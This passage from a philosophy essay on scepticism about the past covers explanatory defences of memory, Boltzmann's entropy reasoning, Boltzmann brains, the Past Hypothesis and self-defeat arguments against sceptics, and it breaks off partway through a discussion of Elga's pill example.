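The remaining answer is that a real past explains our present memories and records better than anything else. Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that the only acceptable explanation of our large, coherent stock of beliefs about the past is that most of our memories are true. Frise, who also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, makes two objections. First, nobody can survey so many beliefs in an instant, so Brandt needed memory even to know what he was explaining. Second, Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes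 ago fits the same facts. Brandt had dismissed it as a fantasy without evidence, but Frise replies that it needs no evidence beyond fitting what we find.

Hasan (2019), in *The Reliability of Memory*, avoids the first objection with an argument short enough to think through in the *specious present*, the brief stretch of time that we seem to experience all at once. His main example is a chirping sound:

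1. I seem to remember hearing chirping for some time.
2. If that memory is correct, I should probably still be hearing it. If it is not, I might be having any of countless other experiences.
3. I do hear chirping.
4. The best explanation of this match is that a real past experience produced the memory.
5. If the match is no accident, my memory would probably have been right had its content been different, so my apparent memories are generally likely to be correct.

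The argument concerns only the sound. Hasan thought he was listening to crickets, but they turned out to be little frogs. He supports the last step with the example of a man who correctly tells you that you are thinking of the number 801,044,193. That one success is enough to suggest that the man has some way of reading your mind and would have been right about other numbers too.

R. F. Harrod had proposed something similar in 1942, and Robert Coburn had found a flaw in it. Suppose the chirping I hear has been coming and going, ten minutes on and ten minutes off, for ten hours, and started again thirty seconds ago. This story also predicts that I hear chirping now, and by Harrod's rules it does so better than my memory of a few minutes' steady chirping does. Hasan replies that the apparent memory is part of what needs explaining. Coburn's story explains the sound but not why I seem to remember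 something that matches it.

A sceptic can repair this by supposing that one hidden cause produced both the memory and the sound. Hasan thinks this is a worse explanation because it requires two connections, one between the hidden cause and the memory and one between the hidden cause and the sound. The ordinary explanation requires only that past experience caused the memory. Patterns of experience tend to continue, which accounts for the sound without a further assumption. He admits that the support may be modest, but says that even slight support would be an achievement, like lifting oneself a millimetre by one's own bootstraps.

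The argument works best for memories of the last few seconds, which Russell's hypothesis doesn't put in doubt. If the world began five minutes ago, a woman who has listened to frogs for two minutes remembers them correctly, and the match she notices has the ordinary explanation. To extend this trust to her memories of Monday, she needs the fifth step, which misleads her. Hasan also uses familiar tunes to support trust in older memories. A person who seems to know how Beethoven's Fifth continues, and then hears it continue that way, has some reason to think she has heard it before. But the newly created woman would have the same experience even though she had never heard it, because her creator supplied both the tune and the apparent memory of it.

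Explanation, like agreement, therefore supports the same beliefs for both women. It does give some reason to prefer the ordinary story to the creation hypothesis. A creator who gets every scorch mark and sulk right must have worked out what a real Monday would have left behind, so his plan contains everything in the ordinary story, and the hypothesis adds the creator. The swap hypothesis also adds something, the copying, which explains nothing the woman can observe. But in a swap the real Monday still happened, so most of what Hasan's argument supports is also true of a duplicate. Her memory of the rice does come from somebody's experience of burning it. Frise adds that the hypothesis of a real past has to do better than all the sceptical hypotheses together, including a world that is five minutes old, one that is six minutes old, and one in which the Earth is old and only its inhabitants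 are new.

### What remains of the doubt

Laurence BonJour, to whom Hasan was partly replying, doubted that any such argument could succeed. He thought that we depend on memory to assemble and keep track of our reasons for all but our simplest beliefs, including our reasons for calling one explanation better than another. Hasan quotes his answer to whether we are then left with scepticism: "In a way, I think that we are." BonJour tried to limit this scepticism by arguing that the doubt is best seen as a challenge to our existence as thinkers who last through time. He said it does not require us to give up particular beliefs, because nobody could follow such a policy without remembering it. Hasan replies that the doubt is hard to limit in this way. If the woman has no reason to think that she has lasted from Monday to Tuesday, it is difficult to see why her belief about the quarrel should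 be exempt from doubt.

Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, defend the more limited claim that memory is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it tends to give out true beliefs when it has taken in true ones. They begin with a dilemma for the sceptic. If memory works too badly for us to have any beliefs, then we have no unjustified beliefs for the sceptic to object to. If it works well enough for us to have beliefs, it must at least preserve information and concepts. The simplest explanation for this is that beliefs come out much as they went in, since altering them would take some extra mechanism.

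They compare memory to a refrigerator. Someone puts in a cauliflower and finds it cold two hours later. She could suppose that the refrigerator cools only cauliflower, but without some special reason to think so, she ought to conclude that it works. They also answer the charge that their argument is circular. A person needs memory to follow the argument, but the accuracy of memory is not one of its premises, and any defence of so basic a faculty will have to use it in this way.

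The defence is reasonable, but psychologists now think that remembering often means reconstructing an event, so "much as they went in" is less obviously the simplest explanation. The defence also does not rule out recent creation, as Frise and McCain agree, because in Russell's world memory may work perfectly while everyone starts with a stock of false beliefs.

### Certainty, knowledge and reasonable belief

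How much this should worry the woman depends on what she wants from her memory. If she wants to rule out every possibility that she is wrong, the basic argument shows that she can't. She cannot be certain, in that strict sense, that the quarrel took place or that she is the person who went to bed on Monday, and none of the four answers is meant to restore that certainty.

Knowledge is a more open question. The basic argument threatens knowledge only if knowing something requires ruling out every possibility in which it is false, and Sven Bernecker denies that it does. He compares knowing to being flat. A table is flat if it has no bumps of the relevant size, even though a microscope would show many smaller ones. He thinks the woman can likewise know about the quarrel if she can rule out the relevant alternatives, such as having quarrelled with her sister instead. The possibility that she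 was only just created is not ordinarily a relevant alternative, so she does not ordinarily have to rule it out.

This fits the way people talk, but according to Bernecker it also means that memory can give the woman knowledge about the past even if she does not know that there was a past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it odd that anyone could know things about the past without knowing that there was one. A reliabilist can avoid this by saying that she may know both if the past is real and her memory works. Either way, whether she knows depends partly on facts that she cannot check. If someone swapped her in the night, and a duplicate is a different person, then she was not the one who shouted, so she does not know that she was.

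A belief can be reasonable without amounting to knowledge. A doctor who sees the ordinary signs of flu can reasonably diagnose flu, even if the patient turns out to have a rare disease that begins in the same way. Unless we accept the reliabilist's account of justification, the newly made woman can believe in her quarrel as reasonably as anyone else, even though it never happened. The basic argument shows that other pasts are possible, but not that any of them is at all likely. To make her belief unreasonable, a sceptic would have to give her some reason to suspect that she is a copy or that the world is new.

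## Physics: memories that arise by chance

Physicists accidentally came close to giving the sceptic a reason to think that a false past is likely. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann was trying to explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and why smoke spreads through a kitchen but never gathers back into the pan. His explanation works very well for the future, but when applied to the past, the same reasoning implies that nearly all our memories and records are wrong.

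### Counting arrangements

Boltzmann's explanation relies on *entropy*, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, illustrates it with a box of 100 coins. Only one arrangement has every coin showing heads, but about 10²⁹ arrangements have fifty heads and fifty tails. If the coins start as all heads and the box is shaken repeatedly, they will soon be mixed, because nearly all arrangements are mixtures. Further shaking could bring back all heads, but the chance is about one in 10³⁰. In Boltzmann's definition, entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the mixture has high entropy and the all-heads state has the lowest possible.

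With more particles, the odds become far more extreme. In *Entropy and Time*, Ambegaokar and Clerk put the chance that a litre of gas will leave just one ten-thousandth of its container empty at one in a number with more than 10¹⁷ digits. This is why the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, is so dependable even though it describes only what is overwhelmingly probable.

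The basic laws of motion are *time-symmetric*, which means that if they permit a sequence of events, they also permit the same sequence in reverse. A film of two billiard balls colliding looks normal when played backwards. A film of burning rice looks wrong in reverse, but the laws of motion would allow the smoke to return to the pan if every molecule had exactly the right velocity. Particle physics contains some exceptions to this symmetry, but *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (Gryb and Friederich, 2025) reports an overwhelming consensus that they are much too small to explain why so many processes run only one way.

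Suppose the woman sees a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water. Nearly all the molecular arrangements that would look like this lead to a glass of plain cool water a little later, so Boltzmann's reasoning correctly predicts that the cube will melt. If the velocity of every molecule in one of these arrangements were reversed, the glass would look the same to her, but its future would be the original arrangement's past run backwards. Since nearly all the arrangements have plain water in their future, nearly all must also have plain water in their past. On this reasoning, the cube was probably never any bigger than it is now, but formed out of the water by chance and is melting again.

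*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone remembers that his ice cream used to be more frozen, though Boltzmann's reasoning makes that very unlikely. The same reasoning applies to the rice, because the kitchen had lower entropy on Monday, before the rice burnt, than it has now. If the woman can reason only from the kitchen's present condition, the scorch marks, the diary entry and the traces in her brain are far more likely to have come together by chance than to have resulted from that lower-entropy past.

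### Ten balls in two urns

A small model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed in 1907 shows where this reasoning goes wrong, if it does. Ten numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. There are 1,024 ways to distribute the balls. Each urn holds five balls in 252 of them, and the first urn holds all ten in only one.

Suppose the first urn now holds eight of the ten balls. The next number drawn has a 0.8 probability of belonging to one of those eight, which would leave seven in the urn, and a 0.2 probability of belonging to one of the other two, which would bring the urn to nine.

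To work out the previous state we need to know something about the history. Suppose we know only that the process has been running for a very long time. Then all 1,024 distributions are equally common, and we can calculate how often the urn reaches eight from seven and how often from nine:

| Previous state | How common it is | Chance of moving from it to eight | How often both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
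| Seven | 120 in 1,024 | 3 in 10 | 36 in 1,024 |
| Nine | 10 in 1,024 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 1,024 |

The urn reaches eight from seven four times as often as from nine, so the previous state was also seven with probability 0.8. *The role of the number of degrees of freedom and chaos* (2015) gives the general rule that, in the long run, a move from one state to another is exactly as common as the reverse move, so a film of the urns would look equally normal in both directions. The balls move at random, but the paper reports much the same behaviour in simulated particles that obey deterministic laws.

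If we also know that all ten balls were in the first urn two steps ago, the previous count must have been nine, because the first move could only take a ball out. The prediction about the next step stays the same, because it depends only on where the balls are now. The count has gone from ten to nine to eight and will probably go on to seven. This one fact about the past gives the sequence a direction, although the rule for moving the balls is still symmetric.

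The process gives us little reason to believe that fact. When the first urn holds eight balls, it held ten two steps earlier only one time in fifty. Someone who had been watching could tell us or leave a note that this was one of those times, and we could reasonably believe the note because it is separate from the balls. The universe is different because notes and brains are made of the same particles whose history is in doubt. What we can conclude therefore depends heavily on which moments we hold fixed, a choice that the physicists Carlo Rovelli and David Wolpert treat as a separate assumption.

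### Why a brain is likelier than a world

Boltzmann suggested that the missing low-entropy past might have come about in one of two ways. The universe might have started in a very improbable state, or it might be so old that such states turn up by chance, an idea he credited to his assistant Dr Schuetz. A formula in Chakraborty's notes shows that the ten balls take 1,024 steps on average to return to the first urn together, while a state with eight there recurs about every 23 steps. With a hundred balls, the average wait is about 10³⁰ steps, which is long but finite. Boltzmann imagined a universe almost entirely in equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, with a few regions that had become ordered by chance. We would find ourselves in one of those regions because nothing could live anywhere else.

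Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that if chance alone accounts for mathematical physicists, they should expect to find the universe as disordered as it can be while still containing them. In *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, Price applies this to the works of Shakespeare. Entropy was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now, so chance produces a world like ours, with all its editions of *Hamlet*, far more often than a sixteenth century with Shakespeare in it. In almost all fluctuations that contain the plays, nobody wrote them. As far as Price knows, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the first to publish this point, in 1939.

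A single brain that seems to remember reading *Hamlet* is a far smaller departure from equilibrium than a planet with libraries, even one where the editions of Shakespeare are fake. Physicists use the term *Boltzmann brain* for a brain with false memories that forms by a chance fluctuation of matter in equilibrium. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) explains that a photograph of a birthday party could form in the same way without any party twenty years earlier. He adds that, because the laws of physics are time-symmetric, the brain's assembly would typically resemble its decay in reverse and take just as long, rather than happening in a flash as usually pictured.

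On Earth, evolution is a much easier way to make a brain than waiting for atoms to collide, because the sun supplies energy in a low-entropy form. Starting from equilibrium, however, the sun and the Earth would first have to form by chance, which is enormously less likely than one brain forming directly.

Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers only if the universe keeps fluctuating in the right way and lasts long enough. A brain needs at least about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and Carroll estimates from this that the chance of one forming in a given place and time is about one in a number with 10⁶⁶ digits. He then compares two imaginary universes, each as large as the part of ours that we can observe:

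| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of ours | A number of seconds with about 10¹²² digits |
| Ordinary observers | Between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ | The same |
| Boltzmann brains | Practically none | A number with about 10¹²² digits |

The upper estimate for ordinary observers is high enough to include conscious beings in computer simulations. Including them doesn't change the result, because the numbers of Boltzmann brains are so extreme that one kind of observer always vastly outnumbers the other. The exact definition of a brain doesn't matter much either.

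Nobody knows which of these universes ours resembles. Astronomers found in 1998 that its expansion is speeding up. If the energy of empty space that seems to cause this stays constant, the universe will end up nearly empty but very faintly warm, and might fluctuate for ever. Carroll and two colleagues argue that empty space would instead settle into a quantum state in which nothing happens, so no brains would form. Empty space might also decay into a different kind of vacuum before any brains could form. Other physicists have argued that quantum gravity allows the universe only a finite number of distinct states, in which case the fluctuations would never stop. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem. Its universe is eternal and fluctuates, but most observers arise from one enormous fluctuation that repeats for ever,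 and they live after a Big Bang, as we think we do.

Even if Boltzmann brains are in the majority, the woman needs a rule for counting her duplicates before she can conclude that she is probably one. Carroll also objects that a theory with this result would undermine its own evidence. If she were a Boltzmann brain, she would be wrong about much more than Monday, since there would be no pan and no brother. But none of this gives her reason to suspect an undetectable swap. In Carroll's short-lived universe, practically no brains form by chance anywhere in about fourteen billion years, so a copy of her will not form in her bedroom overnight.

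### A special beginning

Most physicists and philosophers who work on the problem prefer Boltzmann's other suggestion, that the universe began in a special state of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this assumption the *Past Hypothesis* in *Time and Chance* (2000). It plays the same role as the fact that all ten balls were in the first urn. We also need to assume that every microscopic arrangement that fits this beginning was equally likely. Given both assumptions, entropy has almost certainly been rising ever since, and the ice cube was bigger a few minutes ago because it came out of a freezer.

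Price traces the low entropy to the smoothness of the early universe. About 100,000 years after the Big Bang, matter was spread out almost perfectly evenly. A gas spread that evenly in a bottle would be in equilibrium, but on the scale of the universe an even spread is highly unstable, because gravity pulls matter into clumps. The clumps became galaxies and stars, including the sun, whose light grew the woman's rice.

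The special state has to come at the very beginning. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that placing it at any later date leaves the same problem for the time before that date. If we assumed only that the kitchen had low entropy on Monday morning, it would probably have had higher entropy on Sunday, and Monday's kitchen would have arisen by chance.

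If the universe lasts for ever, fluctuations long after it has reached equilibrium could produce copies of everything we see now, and we might be living in one of them. Ruling this out takes a further assumption. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) discusses Eric Winsberg's solution, the *Near Past Hypothesis*, which states that we live between the low-entropy beginning and the first time the universe reaches equilibrium.

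The natural reason to believe all this is that it explains what we observe. Richard Feynman told his students that if the order around us were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new. Instead, astronomers with better telescopes keep finding more order. This is a good reason to reject Boltzmann's original proposal, but it doesn't apply to a rival proposal in which the fluctuation includes the order they find.

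Chen (2021), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, constructed such a rival. Suppose the universe is mostly in equilibrium, but chance has recently put our region into exactly the sort of condition that a normal history since the Big Bang would have produced. This region, which Chen calls a *Boltzmann bubble*, has in effect been created recently without a creator. It contains the woman, her brother and whatever astronomers will see through their next telescope, and a left shoe in a box usually has a right shoe beside it. But in the basic version entropy was higher yesterday, so nobody burnt any rice. A man who thinks a photograph of a smooth-faced boy shows his younger self is mistaken, because five years ago he had more wrinkles than he has now.

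Chen lets the bubble contain exactly the conditions that the Past Hypothesis and the Near Past Hypothesis allow, so the two theories give our present evidence the same probability. If they were also about equally plausible before we looked at the evidence, we should give each a probability of roughly one half.

The bubble looks contrived. Chen replies that the Near Past Hypothesis is contrived too, since it also simply stipulates that we are in a convenient stretch of time. He adds that borrowing from the Past Hypothesis to describe the bubble need not make the bubble itself more complicated. The first reply seems fair. The second is less convincing, because without the borrowed history Chen would have to specify the matching shoes, fossils and diaries some other way, and it is hard to see how he could do so briefly. Chen accepts that the borrowing may count against his theory but doubts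 that it is decisive.

Chen also considers a longer bubble that includes 500 years of real history, enough to cover all the experiments since the scientific revolution. He does so because Albert had argued that people who doubt the Past Hypothesis must also doubt the experiments from which we learned the laws of physics, which leaves them no reason to believe Boltzmann's argument. In this version the woman did burn her rice, but the Middle Ages did not happen as we think. Larger fluctuations are rarer, so Chen sees no good reason to expect a longer history, whether 501 years or fourteen billion, than the evidence for physics requires.

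### Simplicity and the future

Simplicity might give us a reason to prefer one of the two theories if the evidence does not. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends a "universal inductive prior", a general preference of this kind that in its usual form gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Observers who reason with this prior will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. According to the paper, without some such bias we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contains none.

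Dogramaci, in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, a draft of August 2026, argues that simplicity can't justify the Past Hypothesis without leading to an equally bad scepticism about the future. The argument runs as follows:

1. The bubble predicts our evidence as well as the Past Hypothesis does, so the Past Hypothesis must be more plausible in advance. The only promising reason is that it is simpler.
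2. Consider its mirror image, the *Future Hypothesis*. This states that the universe will have very low entropy at a time as far ahead of us as the Big Bang is behind us.
3. The mirror image is just as simple, and because the laws are time-symmetric it fits the present just as well.
4. So anyone who accepts the Past Hypothesis for its simplicity should accept the Future Hypothesis too.

If the Future Hypothesis were true, adults would shrink into children and omelettes would turn back into eggs. The urns show why. If the first urn holds eight balls now and will hold all ten two steps from now, it has to hold nine after the next step.

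Dogramaci gives another example, in which pool balls are rolling on a frictionless table, most of them on one side. We would normally say that somebody racked them there and broke the rack with a weak shot. But the laws of physics also allow the balls to be on their way to forming a neat rack, which would explain their positions equally well.

Dogramaci thinks the Past Hypothesis and the Future Hypothesis should each be compared with a rival rather than with each other, since they could both be true. The Past Hypothesis competes with the bubble, and the Future Hypothesis with the ordinary expectation that entropy will go on rising. Dogramaci grants an opponent's point that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis makes likely and the Future Hypothesis perhaps does not. But the bubble also predicts that ice will melt once there is some, and nothing we have observed settles either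 comparison. If the Past Hypothesis is preferable to the bubble because it posits low entropy at more times, the Future Hypothesis should be preferable to its rival for the same reason.

This works against someone who thinks that low entropy is simple in itself. Someone else might instead measure simplicity by counting special conditions. A universe with a special beginning and a special end has two, and nothing we have observed requires the second, so simplicity would favour leaving it out. But the bubble also needs only one special condition, so this count favours the Past Hypothesis over the Future Hypothesis but not over the bubble. We are back to asking whether the Past Hypothesis or the bubble is more contrived.

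Dogramaci considers three responses. We could allow people to start from any consistent opinions, but then flat-earthers would be as reasonable as anyone else. We could extrapolate from melting ice cubes to the whole history of the universe, but he thinks that is a weak basis for cosmology. Or we could deny that the laws of physics are time-symmetric, as in versions of quantum theory where particles' states collapse at random. He calls this the least bad option, but he is uncomfortable letting a fear of scepticism settle a question in physics.

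Gryb and Friederich object that there is no independent evidence for strongly asymmetric laws, and that such laws would still need a special beginning. They also object to the Past Hypothesis, partly because there is no agreed way to count the possible states of a universe. Estimates of the probability of a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe have differed by up to 85 orders of magnitude, depending on the method. In their own proposal, the overall size of the universe has no physical meaning. Once they remove it from the equations, time-symmetric laws can describe a universe that evolves away from a midpoint in both directions, and observers on either side see time's arrow pointing away from that midpoint. The counting problem also matters to the sceptic, because Boltzmann's reasoning makes a false past likely only if we know how to count the arrangements, which is much easier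 for gas in a bottle than for the whole universe.

Dogramaci's argument does not cast doubt on the woman's memory of Monday. His sceptical conclusion is about dinosaurs and the Big Bang. He assumes that his evidence includes ordinary facts about his surroundings and that he can keep what he has learnt over time, so he is sure that he "did not just pop into existence seconds ago". That is reasonable to assume in an argument about cosmology, but the woman wanted to find out whether it was true of her.

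## Does the doubt defeat itself?

Dogramaci also needed that assumption because his argument takes much longer than a few seconds to follow. If he had only just come into existence, he could not have worked it out. Anyone who argues that the world is very new likewise relies on having followthe argument, and perhaps on having learnt some physics, but if her conclusion is true she may have done neither. Some philosophers and physicists think this problem is enough to answer the sceptic.

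### An argument takes time

The philosopher Rinard (2019), in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, addresses people who doubt the external world because a brain in a vat could have the same experiences as they do. She uses only premises that such a person could accept:

1. Anyone who accepts this doubt should also doubt the past. The scientists who run the vat might be able to afford only one minute of the brain's existence, and fill it with false memories to make up for the rest. If experience is no evidence against the ordinary vat, apparent memory is no evidence against this one.
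2. Anyone who doubts the past should doubt *complex reasoning*, which means reasoning with too many steps to hold in mind at once. By the time she reaches the conclusion, she only seems to remember that she had good reasons for it.
3. The argument that has brought her to this point is complex.
4. So if she accepts its conclusion, she believes something while also believing that it is irrational for her to believe it. No rational person does that.

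Rinard supports the second step with the case of Candace, who works carefully through a long proof and no longer has the early steps in mind when she finishes. She then learns that she has taken a drug that gives people false memories. It seems she should stop believing the result, even though her proof was faultless. Rinard thinks that doubt about the past should have the same effect as the drug. For the last step, she imagines Randall, who concludes that his evidence does not justify believing that shares will return at least 8 per cent a year. Randall clearly goes wrong when he believes it anyway and puts all his savings into shares.

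A sceptic might retreat to suspending judgement. But if she is confident that she ought to suspend judgement, she has reached that view by complex reasoning, which she no longer trusts. If she suspends judgement about that as well, she has no idea why she is so uncertain. When she sees her own hand and feels inclined to believe it is there, she has no reason to resist. Rinard concludes that we should believe scepticism is false, because some attitude must be rational.

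Her conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption, and she does not identify which of the sceptic's premises is false. Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, replied on the sceptic's behalf, and *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) raises four further objections. A sceptic could, for instance, treat suspended judgement as a rational person's starting attitude, which needs no argument.

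Rinard also considers a being with a much larger attention span than ours, who could hold the whole sceptical argument in mind at once and so accept it without relying on memory. Rinard doubts that this being would find the premises convincing, but argues that even if it did, we should not copy its belief, because in us the belief would undermine itself. That may be good advice, but the argument works only against people with short attention spans. The age of the world does not depend on how many steps anyone can hold in mind, so the argument cannot establish how old the world is.

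Rinard's argument has little force against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, because a woman who has spent the last two of those minutes thinking about the hypothesis would remember her reasoning correctly. The argument is more effective against solipsism of the present moment, which leaves no time for reasoning.

Sorensen (2024), in *Time traveler confirms five minute hypothesis!*, argues that even a long argument doesn't require a long past. He thinks a reasoner needs only *personal time*, the philosopher David Lewis's term for, roughly, the time measured by a traveller's own wristwatch. For example, a woman could spend an hour next week working through an argument, then travel back to three minutes after the world began and draw her conclusion there. She would have reasoned for an hour by her own watch, even though the world was only three minutes old.

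This does not help a woman whose creator has just given her an apparent memory of reasoning, because nobody ever did that reasoning. A duplicate is better off, because somebody did spend an hour on the argument and her memory of it comes from that hour, whether or not the hour counts as hers.

### Learning physics from false records

A person who argues from physics that she is a Boltzmann brain relies on much more than the last few minutes. Carroll thinks it is too quick to reject a universe full of such brains on the usual grounds that we would then be Boltzmann brains ourselves, and we can see that we are not. He imagines a scientist who points out that if the faint radiation from the Big Bang were a chance fluctuation, it ought to disappear. The scientist waits a second, checks the telescope again and finds the radiation still there. A colleague replies that in such a universe, nearly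 everyone who seems to remember waiting and checking is a chance fluctuation too.

Carroll therefore relies on a different objection, which he calls *cognitive instability*, following Albert. People believe in this kind of universe because of telescopes, laboratory results and textbooks. If the woman is a Boltzmann brain, the experiments she remembers never happened, and chance may also have produced her feeling that the reasoning makes sense. She cannot believe both that she lives in such a universe and that she has good reason to think so.

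Carroll admits that an observer might still live in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, and that no evidence could make this noticeably less likely, since the evidence might be another fluctuation. He therefore gives any theory that predicts such a universe a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at the evidence. He rejects the whole theory, not just the idea that we are among its Boltzmann brains. He defends this partly on practical grounds, because nobody could do science while taking such a theory seriously.

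This goes further than the objection justifies. The number of brains that will form in the distant future depends on things like whether the energy of empty space stays constant. It would be surprising if we could settle that by noticing that one answer would leave us without good reasons for believing it.

Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, also calls the hypothesis "self-defeating", and credits the point to the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. He adds that the physics is weaker than it looks. Boltzmann needed to show only that a gas can fluctuate into some state of low entropy, but the hypothesis requires a fluctuation that produces a working brain. A theorem guarantees that a gas in a box will eventually return very close to any state it has been in, but it does not apply if the universe is infinite, which it may be. Even if the theorem applies, it guarantees only the return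 of states that have already occurred, such as a brain on a planet with a long history. To use it to show that a brain will form on its own, we would first have to assume that one can.

### Data, laws and records

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, set out the charge of self-defeat with four letters:

- **D** is all our present data, including our memories and records.
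- **L** is the laws of physics as we know them, which are time-symmetric.
- **R** is the assumption that our records of the past are generally reliable.
- **B** is the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain.

Boltzmann's reasoning makes P(B | D, L), the probability of B given D and L, close to 1. Rovelli and Wolpert accept that step, but they ask how we came to know L. A law of motion connects the state of things at one time with their state at another, but D contains only what exists now. To work out how fast a stone falls, for example, we need a reliable record of where it was a second ago. So D supports L only if we also assume R, in which case P(L | D, R) is close to 1.

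But B contradicts R, because a Boltzmann brain's records are accidents. P(B | D, R, L) is therefore close to 0. To find the probability of B given our data and reliable records, we add the case where the laws are true to the case where they are false:

P(B | D, R) = P(B | D, R, L) × P(L | D, R) + P(B | D, R, not L) × P(not L | D, R)

Rovelli and Wolpert write down only the first product, but the second makes little difference. If P(L | D, R) is 0.99 and P(B | D, R, L) is 0.001, the first product is about 0.001. The laws then have a 0.01 probability of being false, so the second product is at most 0.01, even if B were certain in that case. The total is at most about 0.011, and it should be smaller still because B contradicts R whatever the laws are.

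If the woman does not assume R, she has no reason to believe L, and D alone does not support B. So she has no good argument for B whether or not she trusts her records. Rovelli and Wolpert compare her to a detective who has seen only one of two security videos. In the first video, Bob is in John's house and angry with him when somebody shoots John with Bob's gun. In the second, a robber takes the gun from Bob's coat and fires it. D and L make B look likely only if we leave out R, just as the first video makes Bob look guilty only if we leave out the second.

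Someone might object that the laws could be true whether or not anybody has reason to believe them. Rovelli and Wolpert reply that the probability a person should give to B depends on what she has reason to rely on. This seems right about what the woman should believe, but if she is a Boltzmann brain, she is one even if she has no good argument for it.

The formula also gives only the probability of B assuming R is true. If the woman were 90 per cent sure of R, the formula would not cover the 10 per cent chance that R is false. Rovelli and Wolpert call R a guess, and they defend it because it fits into a coherent and useful picture of the world. In that picture, records are reliable because entropy has been rising, and we know that entropy has been rising because we have records. They accept this circularity, much as Alston accepted circular support for memory. In their view, the Boltzmann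 brain hypothesis is then no more worth worrying about than the possibility that well-hidden elves live among us.

### Choosing which moments to hold fixed

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst are more cautious in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (2025, revised January 2026). They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process that follows the same rules at every date and in both directions of time, like the balls in the two urns. If we know only that entropy is low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after.

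The process does not determine which moment we should start from. Wolpert and colleagues describe the choice as "nailing" the entropy to a known value at one or more times. They argue that the choice has to come from our data and from what we assume before considering them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) similarly holds that a person needs principles from outside physics to work out how strongly to believe that she is a Boltzmann brain. The choice makes a great difference to the past:

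| Moment held fixed | Name of the hypothesis | Entropy before now | Memories of Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Boltzmann brain hypothesis | Falling until now | Probably false |
| The year 1000 | 1000 CE hypothesis | Falling until 1000, then rising | Reliable |
| The Big Bang | Past Hypothesis | Rising ever since | Reliable |
| The Big Bang and the present | None | Rising overall, but perhaps falling very recently | Not necessarily affected |

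Chen's bubble has 500 years of real history, and the 1000 CE hypothesis is a longer version of it. If the hypothesis is true, a Roman coin in a museum never belonged to a Roman, because the coin, like all manuscripts and ruins that seem to date from before 1000 CE, came from a chance fluctuation. But someone who believes this can still trust the records of modern physics, so her belief does not undermine itself. The charge of self-defeat therefore applies only if the supposed creation is recent enough to make the evidence for physics false.

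Wolpert and colleagues also apply their reasoning to the Past Hypothesis. They argue that we should fix the entropy at every moment where we are confident of it, and at no others. By that rule, the Past Hypothesis is wrong to leave out the present, just as the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is wrong to leave out the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues think we know the present entropy at least as well as the entropy at the Big Bang, which cosmologists infer by a very long chain of reasoning. So a physicist who insists on fixing only one moment should, without some further argument, choose the present.

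Holding both moments fixed can rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, but only if we trust our records of the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that before astronomers obtained those records in the early twentieth century, people should have thought the hypothesis as probable as the second law. This is hard to accept, because people had been watching ice melt for thousands of years, but their memories of this are evidence only if memory is reliable, and as far as we know, reliable memory depends on the second law.

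### Bad arguments for true conclusions

Wolpert and colleagues calculate what follows when an argument undermines itself. Let A be the claim that the records of past experiments are reliable. In the standard argument, A makes B very probable, because the records support the laws and the laws support B. But B makes A very improbable.

If we set these probabilities at 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the chance that A and B are both true equals 0.99 × P(A) and also 0.01 × P(B). B must therefore be 99 times as probable as A, so the probability of A cannot be above about 1 per cent. We cannot tell from this whether B is probable, because A and B could both be very improbable.

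Carroll and most other people also want to say that A is almost certainly true. The three probabilities cannot all be right, but the calculation doesn't show which is wrong. In their earlier argument, Rovelli and Wolpert rejected the first because they held that reliable records make B improbable. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the second might be wrong instead. A brain or a notebook exchanges energy with its surroundings, so its records might be reliable even if the universe as a whole had higher entropy in the past.

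They conclude that circular or unstable reasoning makes an argument bad but does not make its conclusion false, and they take no side on whether B is true. A man who thinks it is ten past eight because a stopped clock shows that time has a bad reason for his belief, but he may still be right. Likewise, if the woman's argument defeats itself, she can lose her reason for believing that she was created a moment ago, but this does not show that she was not.

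In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that even the instability is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill that you are fairly sure is aspirin and then read the label on the bottle. The label names Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust the label, you have reason to distrust it. But if you distrust it, you seem to have no reason to think you took the drug, so your eyes should be fine and you should trust the label.

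Elga shows that what you should believe depends on what you thought likely before you looked:

- If you were sure that only Labelscramble could make you see such a label, you should now be certain that you took it. The label is evidence that your eyes are unreliable, and also that they happen to be right this time.
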